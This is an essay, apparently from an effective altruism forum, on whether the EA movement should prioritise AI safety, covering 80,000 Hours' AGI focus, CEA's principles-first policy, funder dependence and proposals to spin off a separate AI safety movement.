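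AGI within ten years is therefore a serious possibility, and the case for it is stronger than in March 2025. A median date of 2050 for a much harder milestone is consistent with this. But the evidence doesn't justify treating 2030 as the expected date, and careers that are useful only if AGI arrives by then are a gamble. Benjamin Todd, who wrote the career guide, said something similar when Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed him in May 2026. His scenarios ranged from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and he argued that a new graduate and a senior official don't need to plan for the same one.

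### Do the risks outweigh everything else?

The announcement disappointed Zach Groff, who works on AI full-time and is mostly persuaded of longtermism. Commenting as zdgroff under Bowerman's post, he argued that ranking existential risk above all other causes seems to require longtermism, and perhaps "fanaticism", which means letting a tiny chance of vast value outweigh a benefit that is nearly certain. Suppose a grant has one chance in a trillion of securing a future with 10²⁰ happy lives. Its expected value is 100 million lives, so someone strictly maximising expected value would choose it over saving a million people for certain. Many people think such reasoning has gone wrong. Groff concluded that a general organisation should give some weight to causes that do not depend on it.

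Koehler replied that the risks from AGI are high enough that putting them first is not fanatical, though doing so may require some concern for people who do not exist yet. Groff found her argument reasonable, agreed that AI was probably the most pressing problem, and disagreed only mildly. He thought the worry about fanaticism was plausible enough that an organisation that starts out general should not overwhelmingly favour AGI.

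They may have been talking about different probabilities. The chance that AI causes a catastrophe could be substantial. Greg Colbourn, a commenter who wants to halt the development of AGI, thought most people in EA put it at between 1 and 20 per cent. Even if the risk is high, the chance that one more researcher prevents a catastrophe is tiny on anyone's view. One vote is also very unlikely to decide an election, but organising voters isn't fanatical, because many votes together have a good chance of deciding it. By the same reasoning, working on AI safety isn't fanatical if the field as a whole has a reasonable chance of reducing the risk, and Koehler's reply is convincing only if one assumes that it does.

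Other commenters argued about whether prioritizing existential risk requires longtermism. Robi Rahman cited an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who observed that extinction would kill you and everyone you know, which is bad enough without any theory about the distant future. Groff answered that the essay was about how to persuade people, not how to compare causes impartially. Michael Dickens wrote that caring about existential risk does not require longtermism, but making it the top priority probably does. In the near term, he argued, work against factory farming looks much more cost-effective, and GiveWell's top charities probably do too.

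Whether AI safety work saves more lives per dollar than global health depends largely on guesswork, as a rough calculation shows. At GiveWell's $5,500 per life, $1 billion would save about 180,000 children, assuming the price did not rise. To save as many of the 8 billion people alive today in expectation, $1 billion of AI safety work would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.0023 percentage points. If $10 billion lowered the risk from 5 per cent to 4.95 per cent, that would be more than twice the reduction needed, even without counting future people, but a fall to 4.99 per cent would be too small. Nobody has measured the effect, and the comparison leaves out animals, where Dickens thought the near-term case was strongest. Longtermism matters here because it keeps AI the top priority even if the work achieves very little per dollar.

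Maxtandy, another commenter, questioned whether preventing extinction is the right aim. He suggested that if people keep control of superintelligent AI and go on eating meat, hundreds of trillions of animals could suffer, which might be worse than human extinction. Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours replied that the organisation talks about "making AGI go well" partly for this reason, since it also wants to prevent a future that locks in terrible values. This broader goal doesn't settle how to weigh animals against people when their interests conflict.

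### Does extra effort still matter?

By 2023 some people in EA, among them David Manheim, were saying that AI safety was no longer neglected. In June of that year Rockwell (2023), in *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?*, asked for a standard for judging this. Jackson Wagner, a commenter, proposed the global response to climate change, which had hundreds of billions of dollars from governments and tens of thousands of people working on strategy and law alone. He suspected that people who called AI safety "non-neglected" meant only that it was no longer automatically a better career choice than every other. Carl Shulman, another commenter, thought public attention was a poor measure. He noted that although Covid-19 had made pandemics front-page news, Congress rejected a good prevention bill and engineered pandemics stayed off the agenda.

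Linch, another forum user, tried to calculate how much funding AI safety would have to receive before pandemic prevention became an equally good use of money. AI safety was then getting about $300 million a year, and work to prevent existential risks from pandemics was getting about $1 billion after an adjustment for quality. On EA's usual test, someone who thinks AI scores ten times higher than pandemics on importance and tractability combined should rate the two equally when AI safety funding reaches $10 billion a year. A person with a moderate advantage in biosecurity should choose that field sooner, when AI safety funding reaches about $1 billion. For someone who thinks AI scores a hundred times higher, both thresholds rise tenfold.

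Coefficient Giving alone expects to spend over $1 billion on AI in 2026. On the tenfold view, then, the field has reached the point where a talented biologist should probably stay in biology, but it is still far from the point where extra money does more good elsewhere. These thresholds assume that spending on pandemics has not changed and that all AI safety money is equally well spent.

In June 2024, a year after Rockwell's question, JWS wrote in *JWS's Quick takes* that AI safety was clearly no longer neglected within EA, and possibly not outside it either. Ben Millwood doubted that this was clear. The claim about EA has since become much easier to defend, but it is less relevant than the claim about the world outside EA, because the harm from an AI catastrophe depends on what the whole world does to prevent it.

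Even if a field is short of people, it is a bad place to send them if nothing they do will help. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, saw no credible path to a safe AGI and thought that 80,000 Hours should campaign to stop AGI development altogether. Koehler was more optimistic than Miller about making AGI safe, and more pessimistic about getting the world to give up such a lucrative technology. Putting AI first does not commit anyone to building it, since the new strategy, she said, included working out how to slow or pause development.

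### Are people in EA the right ones to do it?

Miller also argued that 80,000 Hours had done harm by encouraging people to join AI companies in order to improve them from within. He wrote that the companies hired these people and kept racing. In November, Williams (2026) made a similar charge in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that EA had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. If that is right, more effort from EA could make matters worse. Bowerman had acknowledged part of the problem in 2025, when he named AI companies as places where people can do a great deal of accidental harm and said this made it especially important for anyone working there to keep EA's values in mind. But good intentions are weak protection against an employer's incentives, so the objection counts heavily against jobs that speed up AI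 development, though much less against work in government or independent research.

Focusing on AI might also make it harder for 80,000 Hours to find the people it needs. Romain Barbe, who co-founded a French organisation that raises money for effective charities, discovered EA while searching online for ways to do good with a career. He would have skipped a website about AI, but the broader one led him to translate the career guide and give the largest part of his donations to AI. Groff raised the same concern, citing the survey finding that about 30 per cent of members would probably not have joined an EA that ignored their main cause. Koehler accepted that the audience might shrink, but hoped to reach others, such as older people whom the previous message had not attracted. She also expected the choice of cause to affect a career's impact so much that a smaller audience could still do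 more good.

### From belief to action

Chana Messinger, who had recently moved from CEA to 80,000 Hours, defended the decision, arguing that organisations should act on what they believe. In her view, an adviser fails at its job if it thinks AI is the biggest thing happening in the world and lets its audience miss it. Larks, a forum user, pointed out that 80,000 Hours had never covered every cause. It offered no advice on opera or beach cleaning, for example. On this view, being neutral between causes means being willing to support whichever is best, and 80,000 Hours had decided which that was.

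Ben Plaut, an AI safety researcher, thought this overlooked the choice between helping people do the most good as they see it and helping them do the most good as the organisation sees it. The second policy looks better to anyone confident in their own judgement, but it can damage a community whose members joined to work out for themselves how to do the most good. Jason, another commenter, compared the options to styles of counselling. A therapist can hold firm opinions and keep them out of the session, so an adviser who thinks AI matters most could in principle give balanced advice. He added that 80,000 Hours had never been that kind of adviser, but that it had moved further towards recruiting.

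Several people proposed splitting the organisation. Rockwell wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AGI work under a new name and keep at least a lean version of the original, because newcomers could not quickly replace its 13 years of refinement, trust and prominence in search results. Koehler replied that a new organisation would take time she didn't think they had, and that an organisation committed to the most pressing problems should put its existing resources into them. Rebecca Herbst suggested the reverse, spinning out the work on other causes. Fenwick answered that no separate part of 80,000 Hours did that work, so there was nothing to spin out.

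Jakob Lohmar, a commenter, defended the old model by arguing that some organisation should give career advice across causes and that 80,000 Hours is the best candidate. Jason showed that the same form of argument supports the opposite conclusion if it starts from the need for excellent AI career advice. The choice then depends on which gap another organisation could fill faster. Student organisers were already looking for other advisers to recommend, and CEA, which still promotes EA's principles over any single cause, had neither the staff nor the systems for career advice. Its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, hoped that Probably Good, a smaller career service, would take on much of the work. Jason's comparison favours 80,000 Hours' change of course only if a service like Probably Good can grow, and Probably Good's much smaller size in 2025 was a good reason to worry that it could not.

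Another proposal came from a commenter called untanglerfish, who asked 80,000 Hours to commit publicly to returning to its broader focus if, for example, investment in AI fell below a stated amount or models failed a chosen benchmark by 2030. Bowerman had already promised to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but the strategy that 80,000 Hours published in May 2026 contains no such threshold. It says only that the organisation's activities would change if it no longer considered AI the most pressing problem. 80,000 Hours has shifted its expected date for AGI and now thinks it more likely than not that 2030 will pass without AGI, so on its own view the absence of AGI by then would be weak evidence of a mistake. A threshold would help because, without a test agreed in advance, supporters could explain away almost any delay.

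### Why one organisation and the whole movement can need different answers

A simplified example, with invented numbers, separates two questions that the debate often runs together. Suppose that EA gives a share *a* of its resources to AI and the rest to everything else. Suppose too that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of a budget adds the same amount of good, and that AI deserves three times the weight of all other causes together. The total good is then

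$$V(a) = 3\ln a + \ln(1-a)$$

and it is greatest where an extra dollar does equal good on both sides:

$$\frac{3}{a} = \frac{1}{1-a} \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{3}{3+1} = 75\%$$

So even someone who weights AI this heavily should want a quarter of the movement's resources to go elsewhere. But a small organisation's budget barely changes the total, so it should spend all of it wherever an extra dollar does more good.

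| Movement's share for AI | Value of an extra unit for AI | Value of an extra unit for other causes | Best use of a small organisation's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10.0 | 1.4 | All to AI |
| 60% | 5.0 | 2.5 | All to AI |
| 75% | 4.0 | 4.0 | Either |
| 80% | 3.8 | 5.0 | All to other causes |

AI received less than 30 per cent of the money in the broadest tally of EA funding for 2025. Someone with these weights should therefore have welcomed an 80,000 Hours devoted entirely to AI, but opposed the whole movement doing the same. They should also want the organisation to switch back if AI's share of the movement's funding passed 75 per cent, even if their view of the danger hadn't changed. With equal weights the target would be 50 per cent, and EA could get near that quite soon if Coefficient Giving's spending keeps growing.

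The conclusion that no cause should get all the money comes from using logarithms, which make the first dollar for any cause enormously valuable. It also depends on leaving out what other donors spend. If the budget for other causes included the tens of billions of dollars a year that the world spends on health aid, under the same formula every EA dollar would go to AI. Leaving that money out makes sense only if EA's health charities find opportunities that other donors miss.

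The example also treats 80,000 Hours as small, which is true of its budget but less true of its influence. If other organisations and thousands of readers follow its lead, its decision changes the movement's share far more than its own spending does, and it has to think more like the movement as a whole. Jason thought the duty to serve every cause was stronger for people who run natural monopolies, such as the EA Forum and university groups, because these are hard to duplicate, whereas anyone with funding can start another career service.

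## The objection to treating effective altruism and AI safety as the same thing

If one career service specialises in AI, people who disagree with that focus can still turn to the rest of effective altruism, but they lose that option if the institutions everyone shares, such as university groups and the EA Forum, come to treat AI safety as what EA means. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, raised this worry in 2023 in a comment on a post about the faults of university EA groups. He feared that AI safety would "end up eating EA" if things continued on their current course.

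In the same comment, MacAskill wrote that he was very worried about the next five to ten years and wanted significantly more resources for AI safety. People who accept most of the case for putting AI first can therefore share his objection. It concerns what happens to a movement built around the question of how to do the most good when one answer replaces that question.

He argued that EA would still have great value if AI progress slowed, if AI got so much attention that it was no longer neglected, or if the case for AI safety turned out to be wrong in important ways. He added that there are other ways to do good in any case.

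The first three reasons work like insurance, and events since 2023 have changed how strong each one is. Faster progress in 2026 makes an early slowdown look less likely, but MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, saw a reasonable chance that AI would not surpass people within ten years. He pointed out that investment can't keep growing at its present rate, so if it reaches its limit without producing such a system, the chance of building one in each later year will be much lower. The second reason has become stronger because funding for AI safety has grown several times over. The last reason needs no forecast, because a bednet can save a child this year whatever AI does in the next decade.

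### How an answer can crowd out the question

MacAskill had felt what seemed like social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI, and he worried that he would think very differently if he had moved in other circles. He thought this was hard to avoid in any group that tries to both find the truth and change the world. Someone who believes the world is about to end sees a colleague who disagrees as useless at best and as spreading misinformation at worst. Dissenters can go quiet or leave even when everyone acts in good faith. MacAskill also said that core researchers are often much less certain than the general mood suggests, so newcomers may be conforming to a consensus that the experts don't hold.

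The way local groups measure success can make this worse. MacAskill noted that organisers can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than people who have thought hard about the world's problems and reached their own conclusions. A former EA Germany employee, who spent two years on a CEA grant, felt unable to justify activities without a clear link to results, such as mentoring newcomers or renting a shared workspace. Measuring success this way rewards recruiting people more than helping them think, and it favours AI in particular when a group's funders mainly want more people working on AI.

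Funders also influence organisations more directly. In a separate anonymous survey, leaders invited to the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum rated their organisations' deference to Open Philanthropy at 4.4 out of 7 and their deference to CEA at 2.1. The Open Philanthropy figure is rough, because only 23 of the 45 invitees answered and their ratings varied a lot. The ratings also don't show why organisations deferred. Some may have trusted Open Philanthropy's research, while others may have needed its money.

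Little of this influence seems to take the form of orders. A CEA manager responsible for the EA Forum wrote that nobody at Open Philanthropy had ever asked her to maximise the number of career changes it produced or, as far as she remembered, to change anything else about it. She did include data on career changes in funding proposals, because they helped. A commenter on a post by Zach Robinson, CEA's chief executive, wrote that the work CEA can get funding for affects who wants a job there, and that those employees then choose which experts to consult. A funder can therefore shape an organisation's conclusions without expressing a view on them.

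The experts have their own biases. Robinson acknowledged that people who specialise in comparing causes may be drawn to esoteric arguments, and that the movement has selected its most engaged members for agreeing with its current ideas. He found it somewhat reassuring that the two groups largely reach the same conclusions. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views separately, because they read the same forum, attend the same conferences and often depend on the same funder.

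The leaders' surveys could also reinforce their own results, as Robinson feared, if organisers use them to decide whom to invite next. A simple model with invented numbers shows what this can do. Suppose that people who work on existential risk would give it 80 per cent of resources, and everyone else would give it 40 per cent. If the first group holds a share *s* of the seats, the survey average is

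$$A = 0.8s + 0.4(1-s) = 0.4 + 0.4s$$

When the first group has a quarter of the seats, the average is 50 per cent. If the organisers give the group that share of the seats the following year, and keep adjusting the seats in this way, the average rises to 60 per cent, then 64, and eventually settles at about 67. It rises even though nobody has changed their mind and no new evidence has come in. If the first group began with nearly all the seats, the average would fall to 67 instead. Because the average settles at the same figure wherever it starts, it eventually can't be used to tell how many people in the movement hold each view.

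In the real surveys, the average share for AI instead fell between the 2023 and 2024 forums, when the organisers invited a different mix of people. This still fits Robinson's concern, because it suggests that the choice of guests can change the result a great deal.

Newcomers see which jobs are open, what people discuss online and, increasingly, what the news says, but none of this process. MacAskill thinks the EA Forum matters most to people who are busy with their careers and don't attend events, since it is their main evidence of what the movement cares about. News coverage now barely distinguishes EA from AI safety. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) covered the US administration's attacks on EA for promoting AI "doom". eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) introduced readers to the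 movement through its close ties to AI companies. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) complained that a movement that had funded bednets and campaigns for cheaper housing was now known for saying that AI will kill everyone. She added that many members, even among those working on AI safety, don't believe this. For people who first hear of EA through such coverage, the decision to join will mostly depend on whether they already care about AI.

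These mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has measured how strong they are, and they have not made the membership uniform. In the 2024 EA Survey, members rated global health about as highly as AI. The pressure is probably greatest among full-time staff and organisers, whose income and friendships depend on the movement.

### The principles-first policy

In *Three journeys for effective altruism*, a 2024 talk in London, Robinson said that the committee that hired him had been open to a chief executive who focused only on AI. In August 2024, *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* committed CEA to promoting EA's general principles instead of any one cause area. Robinson wrote in it that "EA is not AI safety", and that it is not longtermism or effective giving either.

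His four principles match those on the movement's website: scope sensitivity (caring how many individuals an action helps, and by how much), impartiality, a scout mindset (trying to find out what is true) and recognising trade-offs.

Robinson claimed that organising a movement around these principles helps people working on different causes learn from each other. AI safety advocates have asked experienced animal campaigners how to approach regulation and how to press companies into adopting voluntary safety measures, and he doubted that the two groups would have met without EA. He also claimed that members change their minds. In a 2019 survey, 42 per cent said they had put a different cause first when they joined. But some of them may have changed to fit in rather than because of a good argument, so the figure is also consistent with MacAskill's worry about social pressure.

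The principles also attract people whom no single cause would. In the talk, Robinson cited a survey in which 73 per cent of respondents said EA's ideas had mattered more than any specific cause in getting them involved. He gave himself as an example. A friend spent years trying to interest him in AI safety, which he regarded as a delusion of privileged technology workers. Robinson then joined Open Philanthropy because he liked the idea of a job devoted to helping people as much as possible, and worked on global health and farm animals. He changed his mind about AI through long conversations with people who shared his values, many of them vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the global poor.

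Robinson's story supports the policy, but it might also worry MacAskill, because Robinson too ended up putting AI first. A sceptic could see promoting EA's principles as a slower but more effective way of recruiting for AI safety. Robinson said he hoped CEA would help humanity deal with advanced AI, but that this was not his only reason for promoting the principles. He was still unsure how to compare causes and thought people inspired by EA did valuable work on animals and human health.

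He argued only that there should be room for both this approach and building up specific fields, and said that CEA would take this one. He did not claim that it does more good. He also agreed with critics about some of EA's faults, including echo chambers and conflicts of interest. If the movement could not fix them, he wrote, that would be a reason to put more effort into single causes instead.

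The policy didn't promise equal treatment either. Robinson expected AI to remain the most prominent cause, given the views of CEA's main funder and of the movement's most experienced people. He wrote that CEA cares about existential risk and is also "incentivized to care about" it. He himself had come to rank AI well above other existential risks. In the London talk he called AI's leading position appropriate, but said global health, animal welfare and biosecurity should keep "a meaningful stake". He didn't say how large that stake should be, so it is hard to tell when CEA would be breaking its promise.

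Readers disagreed about whom the policy was for. Robinson regards members as CEA's team, not its customers. One commenter compared members to parishioners, whom a church must serve to survive, and thought CEA should change its name if it would not serve them. Another replied that CEA is the Centre for Effective Altruism, not the centre for effective altruists. That reply is consistent with the principles, but if CEA does not answer to members, its funders are the only outsiders with real power over it.

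### What CEA has done since

CEA has kept the policy. Zach Robinson and Oscar Howie, its chief of staff, published a strategy for 2025 and 2026 that promised a principles-first approach "rather than becoming an AI org". Its main goal was growth, which CEA had deliberately put off in 2024. They also counted EA's dependence on a few funders and its damaged reputation among the greatest risks to EA's long-term resilience.

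*Building sustainable momentum* (Robinson and Howie, 2026) reports that the number of people using CEA's programmes rose by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025 at every level of involvement, against a target of 7.5 to 10 per cent. Spending on the same activities rose by only 0.4 per cent. For 2026, CEA aimed for another 10 to 15 per cent while preparing for much faster growth from 2027. This growth counts against the idea, common after FTX collapsed, that EA was dying and AI safety would take over whatever was left, though it does not necessarily mean that EA's larger audience thinks more independently.

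Sarah Cheng ran the team behind the EA Forum before she left for 80,000 Hours. In *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), she divided effective altruism into working out how to do the most good and putting the answer into practice. Growth mostly helps the second, and she was not convinced that the first was healthy. She also doubted that CEA was looking after it. CEA had cut the staff time it spent on the Forum from about five full-time posts to about two in 2025, and to a little over one and a half in 2026. Cheng had wanted to concentrate on attracting good writing from a small group of strong contributors, but this did not fit CEA's goals at the time.

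So in the two years after CEA announced that EA was about a question, it put much less work into the main public place for discussing it. By Cheng's account, AI safety had little to do with the decision. Growth targets can crowd out thinking just as targets for AI recruits can. Cheng was more hopeful about the future, because conversations at CEA had led her to expect that its strategy from 2027 would start to cover the first half as well. She meant that CEA should make sure someone keeps working on the question, not that it should do the research itself.

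### If the question has an answer, why keep asking it?

Some people who work on AI safety think this effort is no longer necessary. In MacAskill's sympathetic summary of their view, EA was very useful because it helped them see how important AI would be about ten years before everyone else did. Now that they have found "the key thing of our time", they can just work on it.

He gave two answers. First, he expects the next two decades to bring more change than the last couple of centuries, and it would be very surprising if the priorities people chose beforehand stayed right throughout. Second, he could already name important problems that advanced AI will create and that AI safety, as usually understood, does not cover. He also pointed to movements that had stopped questioning their positions. For example, some environmentalists still oppose nuclear power, which he sees as an old position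 that the movement finds culturally hard to drop.

Senior people in EA were less sure that they had missed a major cause. In the 2023 forum survey, invitees estimated the probability that some cause deserves more than 20 per cent of EA's resources but gets little attention. The average of the 31 answers was 26 per cent, pulled up by a few high estimates, and the median was 10 per cent. Several invitees complained that the question was badly defined.

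Even 10 per cent can be enough to justify looking. Suppose, with invented figures for everything except that probability and the 20 per cent threshold, that a thorough search would find such a cause half the time if it exists, and that money moved there would do five times as much good as before. The expected gain is

$$0.10 \times 0.5 \times 0.20 \times (5-1) = 4\%$$

of everything the movement achieves. A search that costs 2 per cent of its resources would then be worth twice its price. If the new cause were only one and a half times as good, however, the gain would be 0.5 per cent, and the search would be a waste.

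The calculation is a reply to people who think that being 90 per cent sure is a reason to stop searching. It doesn't show that thousands of members need to keep an open mind, since a research institute of 50 people could do the searching. The case for a whole movement is that someone has to be willing to move to the new cause once it is found, and people who joined only because of AI have little reason to.

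Changing fields also has drawbacks. Nick, a commenter on MacAskill's essay, warned against pushing people towards the next idea once they have built up skills and contacts in a field. He noted that many of the world's largest charities are more than 50 years old, and that even OpenAI, in a fast-moving industry, was founded a decade ago. MacAskill replied that EA is about doing the most good, not just a lot of it, and that it could lose a meaningful part of its impact by choosing poor priorities. The two positions are fairly easy to combine, since a 45-year-old malaria specialist should usually stay in the field, while a 20-year-old student loses little by considering every option. This is why the argument over AI is so heated in university groups.

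Short timelines are a more serious challenge, because a new priority that takes five years to develop will come too late if AGI arrives in three. But few people can be confident that AGI will arrive that soon, and a movement can prepare for both early and late arrival more easily than a single person can.

### Neutral between causes, but dependent on one funder

A movement can be open to every cause and still spend most of its effort on one. MacAskill compared EA to Y Combinator, which invests in very early-stage start-ups. It accepts companies from any sector and chooses those it expects to make the most money. He wrote that something like 90 per cent of the companies it has recently backed are AI companies, although the only primary source he could find said "over 50%", for the winter 2024 batch. MacAskill added that it would be a mistake for everyone in EA to focus on AI. He also worried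 about the opposite mistake, that a principles-first approach could become an excuse for keeping the movement's old causes.

The comparison with Y Combinator shows that counting conference talks can't settle whether CEA is biased. But Y Combinator has two advantages over CEA. It eventually finds out whether it chose well, because its companies make money or fail. It also chooses companies for the same reason its backers invest, which is profit. If its largest backer would fund only AI companies, a portfolio that was 90 per cent AI would be evidence of what the backer wanted, and an outsider could learn very little from it about which companies were best.

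CEA has been in roughly that position at least once. In 2024 it devoted its San Francisco Bay Area conference to global catastrophic risks. Robinson attributed the choice to the funder's priorities, CEA's interest in trying single-subject events, and the kind of people who had attended before. Nobody outside CEA can tell how much each reason counted. The 2025 conference had no such theme and was the largest EA Global in the US since 2022, which suggests that a general event could still draw a crowd there.

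Someone at Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, suggested judging organisations by the causes they end up working on. If 80 per cent of the charities it started worked on animals, this person would call Charity Entrepreneurship an animal organisation, whatever its website said. By that standard Y Combinator is an AI investor. The same person also suggested asking how likely an organisation is to adopt a new cause that could rival its current favourite. This is a better test of neutrality, because the result depends on what the organisation would do if the evidence changed. Y Combinator would probably pass, since it would back farms if they made more money. CEA would pass only if it could follow the evidence even when its funder did not.

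The reader who commented on Robinson's post made a similar point using FTX. Existential risk did not become more important when Bankman-Fried started giving money away, or less important when his fraud came to light. If the movement's emphasis depends on a donor's fortune, it doesn't reflect importance. The reader wanted CEA to tell newcomers early on when EA emphasises a cause for practical reasons, such as the availability of money. They also wanted published rules to protect the institutions that everyone in EA relies on. One rule would be not to judge organisers by which causes their members choose. Funders could still pay to recruit people for work on existential risk, but would have to label the programme as recruitment for that work.

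CEA already follows some rules of this kind. Its moderators don't accept or reject Forum posts based on their cause, and its main conferences are open to applicants who work on unusual problems if they can make a case for them. These rules protect individuals better than they protect the balance between causes, which still depends on what CEA chooses to promote and what its donors will pay for.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has broader aims than its AI spending suggests. On 23 July 2026 it announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell, up from the $175 million it had committed for the year, though it said this could be a one-off. AI's share of its 2026 giving could be well below what the earlier figure implied, depending on when it pays the money. The gift does less to change CEA's incentives, because most of CEA's money has come from the part of the foundation that works on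 catastrophic risks.

CEA has responded to this dependence mainly by merging in July 2025 with EA Funds, which collects donations and makes grants in several cause areas. Its Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million that year, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. The funds for global health, the long-term future and EA's own infrastructure operated at a minimal level while CEA looked for people to run them. The merger should give projects outside AI more places to apply, but the donations go to grantees and don't pay for CEA itself, which cost $21.8 million to run in 2025. CEA says it wants to diversify its own income too. Until it does, the hardest test of its principles-first policy will still be a decision that its largest funder dislikes, and CEA has not yet faced one in public.

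## The proposal for a separate AI safety movement

In the 2023 comment where he warned that AI safety might absorb EA, MacAskill proposed preventing this by creating a separate movement for AI safety, which he thought was now big enough to have one. That would relieve some of the pressure on CEA, since a funder who mainly wants more people working on AI could pay another organisation to recruit them.

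Barnes illustrated the idea in September 2023 with three diagrams of overlapping circles. The first covers the years up to about 2022, when a smaller AI safety field overlapped heavily with EA. The second shows 2023, after the field had grown. The third shows the future Barnes preferred, in which EA and AI safety each grow into new areas instead of overlapping more. Barnes wrote that AI safety would spread among people who research and build AI, while EA would grow in other causes and as a movement about doing good in general. EA would then relate to AI safety as it does to global health, a field it contributes to but that would carry on without it.

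Barnes called this rough speculation, and a reader writing as Vaipan asked what the diagrams were based on besides intuition. Nobody in the discussion gave figures for the overlap with AI safety. The diagrams work better as a description of a goal, though they don't show what would have to separate.

### Names, institutions and people

AI safety could be separate from EA in its name, its institutions or its people without being separate in all three. If CEA ran an AI safety conference and left EA out of the publicity, only the name would be separate. If another organisation ran the conference with other funding, the institution would be separate too, although most of the audience might still have come to the subject through EA. An EA group could also run a course attended mainly by engineers with no background in EA.

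MacAskill argues that if AI safety had its own conferences, courses and local groups, those run by EA could give more time to other causes and to how to choose between them. People might also find it easier to express doubt about the danger from AI in groups that exist to compare problems. A new name would achieve little of this if the same people kept running the same events with the same aims.

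Michael Plant, a philosopher who replied to Barnes, compared EA to a university, where people learn how they can do the most good and then leave to do it. Someone who wants to work on global development does not have to stay in the EA community, and Plant expected the same to become true of AI safety. EA would still have a purpose, because new people would keep arriving and a few would have to stay to teach them.

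The comparison supports having places outside EA for people to go, but it gives no reason to stop teaching AI safety inside EA. Hospitals don't replace medical schools, and medical schools need some of their graduates to return as teachers. If everyone convinced by the case for AI safety left EA, newcomers would hear that case from people who had rejected it.

Separate institutions would also not resolve one of Vaipan's complaints. Vaipan suspected that people who struggle to find a job switch to AI because the money is there, without being convinced that it matters most. They would have the same incentive if the AI jobs were in a separate movement.

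### What AI safety could gain

The case from the AI safety side is mostly about reaching more people. At EA Global in London in 2023, David Nash, who also replied to Barnes, met someone who had completed an AI safety fellowship but hadn't known that the conference covered the subject. This person came only because somebody suggested it. Nash thought many others would probably have got involved sooner if they had come across AI safety as a subject in its own right. One anecdote can't show how many. Clearer publicity for EA Global would also have solved this person's problem, so the example supports a separate name more than a separate conference.

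Some people would stay away even if they knew about the conference, because they don't share EA's ethics. David Manheim observed that many AI safety people within EA didn't accept its wider ideas either. They were worried about a threat that might arrive soon, and weren't particularly committed to comparing causes impartially or to extending moral concern to animals and future people. Manheim was glad to have them, and saw plenty of room in the field for people who don't care about effectiveness in EA's sense. Another forum writer argued that both sides needed the split, so that people could join a movement against existential risk without first accepting duties to future generations, and join EA without being told that existential risk is the most altruistic thing to work on.

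Nick Laing, who works in global health, suspected that people in EA favour supporting technical research and quiet policy work by others in EA, and that this holds back campaigners for a pause in AI development and people in AI ethics. He called this highly speculative. If he is right, a new name will not help, because the people who choose which projects to support would have to change.

### What a split could cost

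The reader who had compared EA's health spending with the world's, writing as lilly, had heard people who work on global health wonder at EA conferences whether they still belonged. They have many other organisations they could join, so lilly feared they would leave if EA kept expanding its AI safety work. This is mainly a reason to make AI safety a separate movement. But it also shows a weakness in the proposal, because an EA without AI safety would depend on the people who can most easily leave. If they leave before the split, EA will regain room for other causes but have few people left to work on them.

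Before applying to his first EA Global, in Boston, Laing asked the organisers whether it would be worth attending. They expected about 10 per cent of attendees to focus on global health and development, and aimed to devote about 15 per cent of the content to it. Laing took this to mean 100 to 150 people, which satisfied him, but with half as many he would have started to doubt whether to go. If others feel the same way, each person who stays away makes the event less useful to others interested in global health, and a modest decline in their attendance can turn into a large one. By March 2026 Laing was warning that discussion of global health on the EA Forum was slowly dying.

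A member who works outside AI described the same problem in 2026, in a discussion of Matt Reardon's project to revive in-person EA communities. The member agreed that AI was the most important issue of the time, but had already built a career elsewhere, and argued that someone with time for two conferences a year may get more from those in their own field. Others replied that funding and jobs outside AI were growing, and the member conceded having overstated the decline in funding. Reardon doubted that EA had ever offered established specialists more than their own field's conferences do. He thought its professional value lay in helping people choose a field. On that view, which is close to Plant's, the member has already received EA's main professional benefit, and their moving on harms EA only if nobody remains who can teach newcomers about global health.

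A supporter of a broad EA objected to MacAskill's comment in the discussion under *University EA Groups Need Fixing*. This commenter wrote that many people work on AI safety because EA's principles led them to it, and that pushing them out would go against everything the movement stands for. EA should be proud of having taken AI seriously early, the commenter argued, because this was good evidence that its principles work. The commenter was happy for people with no interest in EA to build their own AI safety movement, but thought it seemed backwards for EA to pay for it when EA's own movement-building was already short of resources.

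In reply, someone else described a modest split, with AI safety conferences, university groups and local meet-ups whose members would at first overlap heavily with EA's and then drift apart. Another commenter feared that each side would then hear a narrower range of views, since people who want to help the present generation and people who worry about the distant future at least still met at the same conferences. The person who had proposed the meet-ups saw little conflict, expecting a decent proportion of AI safety people to keep coming to EA events. That is plausible for the first few years, when most of them would have friends in EA, but less so for the people a separate movement is supposed to attract, who would have no reason to come.

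Geoffrey Miller wanted even more overlap between AI safety and the rest of effective altruism. He was writing an essay on what AGI would mean for animals and had found very little on the subject. Researchers usually talk about aligning AI with human interests, and he thought animal advocates could tell them a lot about the interests of the other 70,000 or so vertebrate species. He thought people in global health could help too. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development say the world has a moral duty to build AGI because it would end poverty and disease, and people who work on those problems are well placed to judge whether AGI is necessary to solve them.

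In May 2025, Aldred (2025) put some of the questions from the leaders' surveys to forum users in general, in *Community Polls for the Community*. A user called JoA agreed in principle that AI safety outreach should do without EA ideas, since the case for safer AI appeals to far more people than EA does. But JoA feared that people recruited this way would care about little besides human survival and would ignore the possible suffering of animals and digital minds. Michael Dickens thought people in AI safety should adopt EA principles such as scope sensitivity, but doubted that trying to instil them was a good use of money.

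JoA also mentioned AI for Animals as a good example of work on a specific cause that draws new people in. So a subject between two fields can have its own venue even if the two movements don't stay together as a whole. It still needs a few people who know both fields and a funder who cares about the result. A new name would not threaten either, but completely separating the movements' people and money could.

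### Whether AI safety should be a movement at all

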